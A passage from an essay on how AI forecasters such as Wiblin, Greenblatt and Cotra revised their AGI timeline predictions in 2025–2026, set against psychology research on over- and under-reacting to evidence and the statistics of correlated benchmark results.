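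Lifland's approach was closer to shrinkage. When the group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, he kept his own median at 2030 to allow for undiscovered errors. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate, and he still moves the new model's dates later, though by less.

### The slump of late 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to widespread disappointment, and many people concluded that AI progress was slowing. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of the first general AI system moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year.

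Rob Wiblin explained the new mood in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of his 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in January 2026 (Wiblin, 2026). He argued that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models had come from letting them think for longer. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but the world didn't have enough chips for further tenfold increases. So he saw reason to doubt that progress in 2026 and 2027 would match 2025, and said he would be "pretty shocked" to see AI research fully automated in 2027.

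In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) withdrew much of an argument he had published six months earlier, calling it perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published", and brought his dates forward by about a year. By then many programmers had started using AI agents, and an analysis by Redwood Research had undercut his main argument. It found that the cost of an AI success on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of what a person would cost, and that models were using far more computing power mostly because people were giving them far bigger jobs.

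The January episode looks like an over-reaction because Wiblin already had the evidence against it. In the same recording he noted that the ECI had risen twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and that GPT-5 was in the middle of the faster trend. He had given more weight to a persuasive explanation of why progress ought to slow than to a record that showed no slowing. But he said he wasn't confident in the explanation, since companies had always found something new to scale up when the last thing stopped working.

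He may have done it again in July, when he remarked that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once predicted hadn't arrived, "at least not yet". By October AI had solved hundreds of open problems. He also took two models released two months apart as a sign that Anthropic had returned to its old rate after the Mythos jump, though he warned that two points couldn't settle it. METR's later assessment mostly supported a lasting acceleration.

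Greenblatt's revisions are easier to follow because he gave probabilities. At the start of 2025 he estimated about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. After GPT-5 he lowered it to 15%. He had thought time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, and they didn't come close, so some reduction was reasonable. A reader asked whether he was reading too much into a single release.

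He then explained his change of mind in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex had both beaten his expectations, but that alone didn't change his forecast much, because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations too. He had also seen agents finish programming jobs that would take a person months, provided a computer could easily check the work. His probability rose to a little under 30%, or perhaps 26% on his strictest definition, almost exactly where it had been before the two revisions.

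Cotra so far seems to have revised too far upward. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours. After METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she now expected over 100 hours. Growing from 12 hours to 100 in ten months takes about three doublings, or one every 3.3 months, so her revision assumed that the 12-hour estimate was roughly right and that growth would be at least as fast as METR's fastest estimate. METR's November figure for the best public models was 27 hours, close to her January forecast.

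Cotra quoted that number's error range and wasn't relying on it alone. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, and agents had built a working browser and a compiler. She was also guessing at a true value that she doubted METR could measure, and METR's newer tasks are harder than the ones she had in mind. Still, a forecaster who started from the shrunken estimate of 8.6 hours and assumed a doubling every four months would have arrived at about 49 hours. On the ECI, Cotra's unrevised January forecast of 169 was too low, as Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November.

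#### Checking revisions before the outcome is known

A run of probabilities on a question such as whether AI research will be automated by 2029 can be checked before the answer is known. A forecaster who already expects to be more optimistic next month should be more optimistic today, so if p is the current probability and q the next one, q should equal p on average. The average of (q − p)² is then the average of q² minus p², which is the same as the average fall in p(1 − p). The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty, and is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) developed this into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. Over many questions, the squared changes should add up to the total fall in uncertainty.

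Greenblatt's forecast moved from 25% to 15% to 26%, and the squares of those two changes add up to 0.022. His uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), went from 0.188 to 0.192, so he moved without becoming any surer. One such sequence doesn't prove that he was reacting to noise, since a good forecaster will sometimes receive bad news followed by good news. The same pattern across dozens of a forecaster's questions would show that they were reacting to noise.

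### What psychologists have found

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed how poorly people allow for regression to the mean. Participants read descriptions of a single practice lesson by a student teacher. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, although one lesson is a weak guide to a career. Instructors at an Israeli flight school made a related mistake. They noticed that pilots usually did worse after praise for an excellent manoeuvre and better after a reprimand for a poor one, and concluded that praise was harmful, but chance would have produced the same pattern without any feedback.

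AI forecasters know about regression, which is why Todd and Greenblatt hedged. Their difficulty was deciding how much evidence a surprise contained. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Dale Griffin and Tversky separated the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how much of it there is). Participants were told that a coin favoured one side, landing on it three times in five, and had to say how likely it was to favour heads. Three heads in three spins and 18 heads in 33 spins are equally good evidence, because only the surplus of heads over tails matters, and it is three in both cases. The odds that the coin favours heads are then (0.6/0.4)³, or 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. But people were overconfident after three out of three and not nearly confident enough after 18 out of 33.

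The disappointment over GPT-5 resembles three heads in three spins, because it was a vivid impression of one launch. The ECI is more like the 33 spins, because each new model moves it by a few points at most but dozens of models and benchmarks support the trend. Wiblin had both kinds of evidence and gave more weight to the launch and the explanations for it. For Cotra, the striking but thinly supported evidence was METR's 12-hour figure.

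Whether people revise too much or too little also depends on the setting. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Cade Massey and George Wu had participants watch a series of coloured balls and judge whether the source had switched from one urn to another. Participants focused on the balls they saw and paid too little attention to how often switches happened and how informative each ball was. They therefore over-reacted when switches were rare and the balls uninformative, and under-reacted when switches were common and the balls informative.

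In one hypothetical setting, changes happen 2% of the time and a result is 1.5 times as likely after a change as before it, so the probability of a change given that result is 3%. In another, changes happen 20% of the time and the result is nine times as likely after a change, so the probability is 69%. A forecaster who answers "about 30%" in both settings overestimates the probability tenfold in the first and misses a probable change in the second.

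The AI record loosely fits this finding. Most forecasters revised too little in response to benchmark percentages, which are fairly precise and come from a field that has changed quickly. Some revised too much in response to time horizons near the top of METR's range and the reception of a single launch, both of which are noisy. But these are only a handful of cases, and it's easy to classify them in hindsight so that they fit.

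The best evidence on how good forecasters revise comes from a four-year tournament on world politics. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (*Small Steps to Accuracy*, 2020) analysed over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters changed their estimates often and by small amounts. The weakest either repeated their first answer or made rare, large changes.

People who made small changes were more accurate mostly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. Training improved accuracy partly by reducing the size of changes, so making smaller changes probably helps somewhat. But news arrived gradually on most of the questions. When the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24% in one announcement, a forecaster who moved a point or two at a time would have needed most of a year to catch up. Small changes suit forecasts of when research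 will be automated, because most news is weak evidence about that date, but Greenblatt, Wiblin and Kokotajlo all made large changes to theirs.

### Few questions with one cause

Experts did better than superforecasters on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, but the size of their advantage depends on how closely related the results were. If the results were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities gives a joint probability of about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, a ratio of 65 to 1. But all four results came largely from the same improvement in language models. If that improvement was enough to produce all of them, each group's joint probability is the lowest of its four, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the ratio is under 4 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between the two, probably closer to the lower one.

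The same problem affects the AI Digest's five benchmarks. By a standard formula, n results with an average correlation of c count as about n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. At a hypothetical correlation of 0.6, five benchmarks count as about 1.5 independent results, and Todd's two misses, both on benchmarks and both too low, count as little more than one. This may be why people with short and long timelines scored about the same in the survey. In the 2022 tournament, too, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

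A run of surprises in one direction also rewards forecasters who are merely biased in that direction. Since 2022, someone who always guessed high on AI benchmarks would have beaten most careful forecasters without ever revising a forecast, and would have been badly wrong mainly on SWE-bench Verified. Only a period of slower progress could distinguish that person from a skilled forecaster.

The published record is also selective. Todd, Cotra and Wiblin all wrote about their errors after events had made them interesting. The AI Futures Project reported survey ranks of 10th, 16th and 41st, but only for staff who agreed to share their names. Many more AI questions resolve on 31 December 2026, but most depend on the same few models from the same few companies, so they will add perhaps one or two independent tests.
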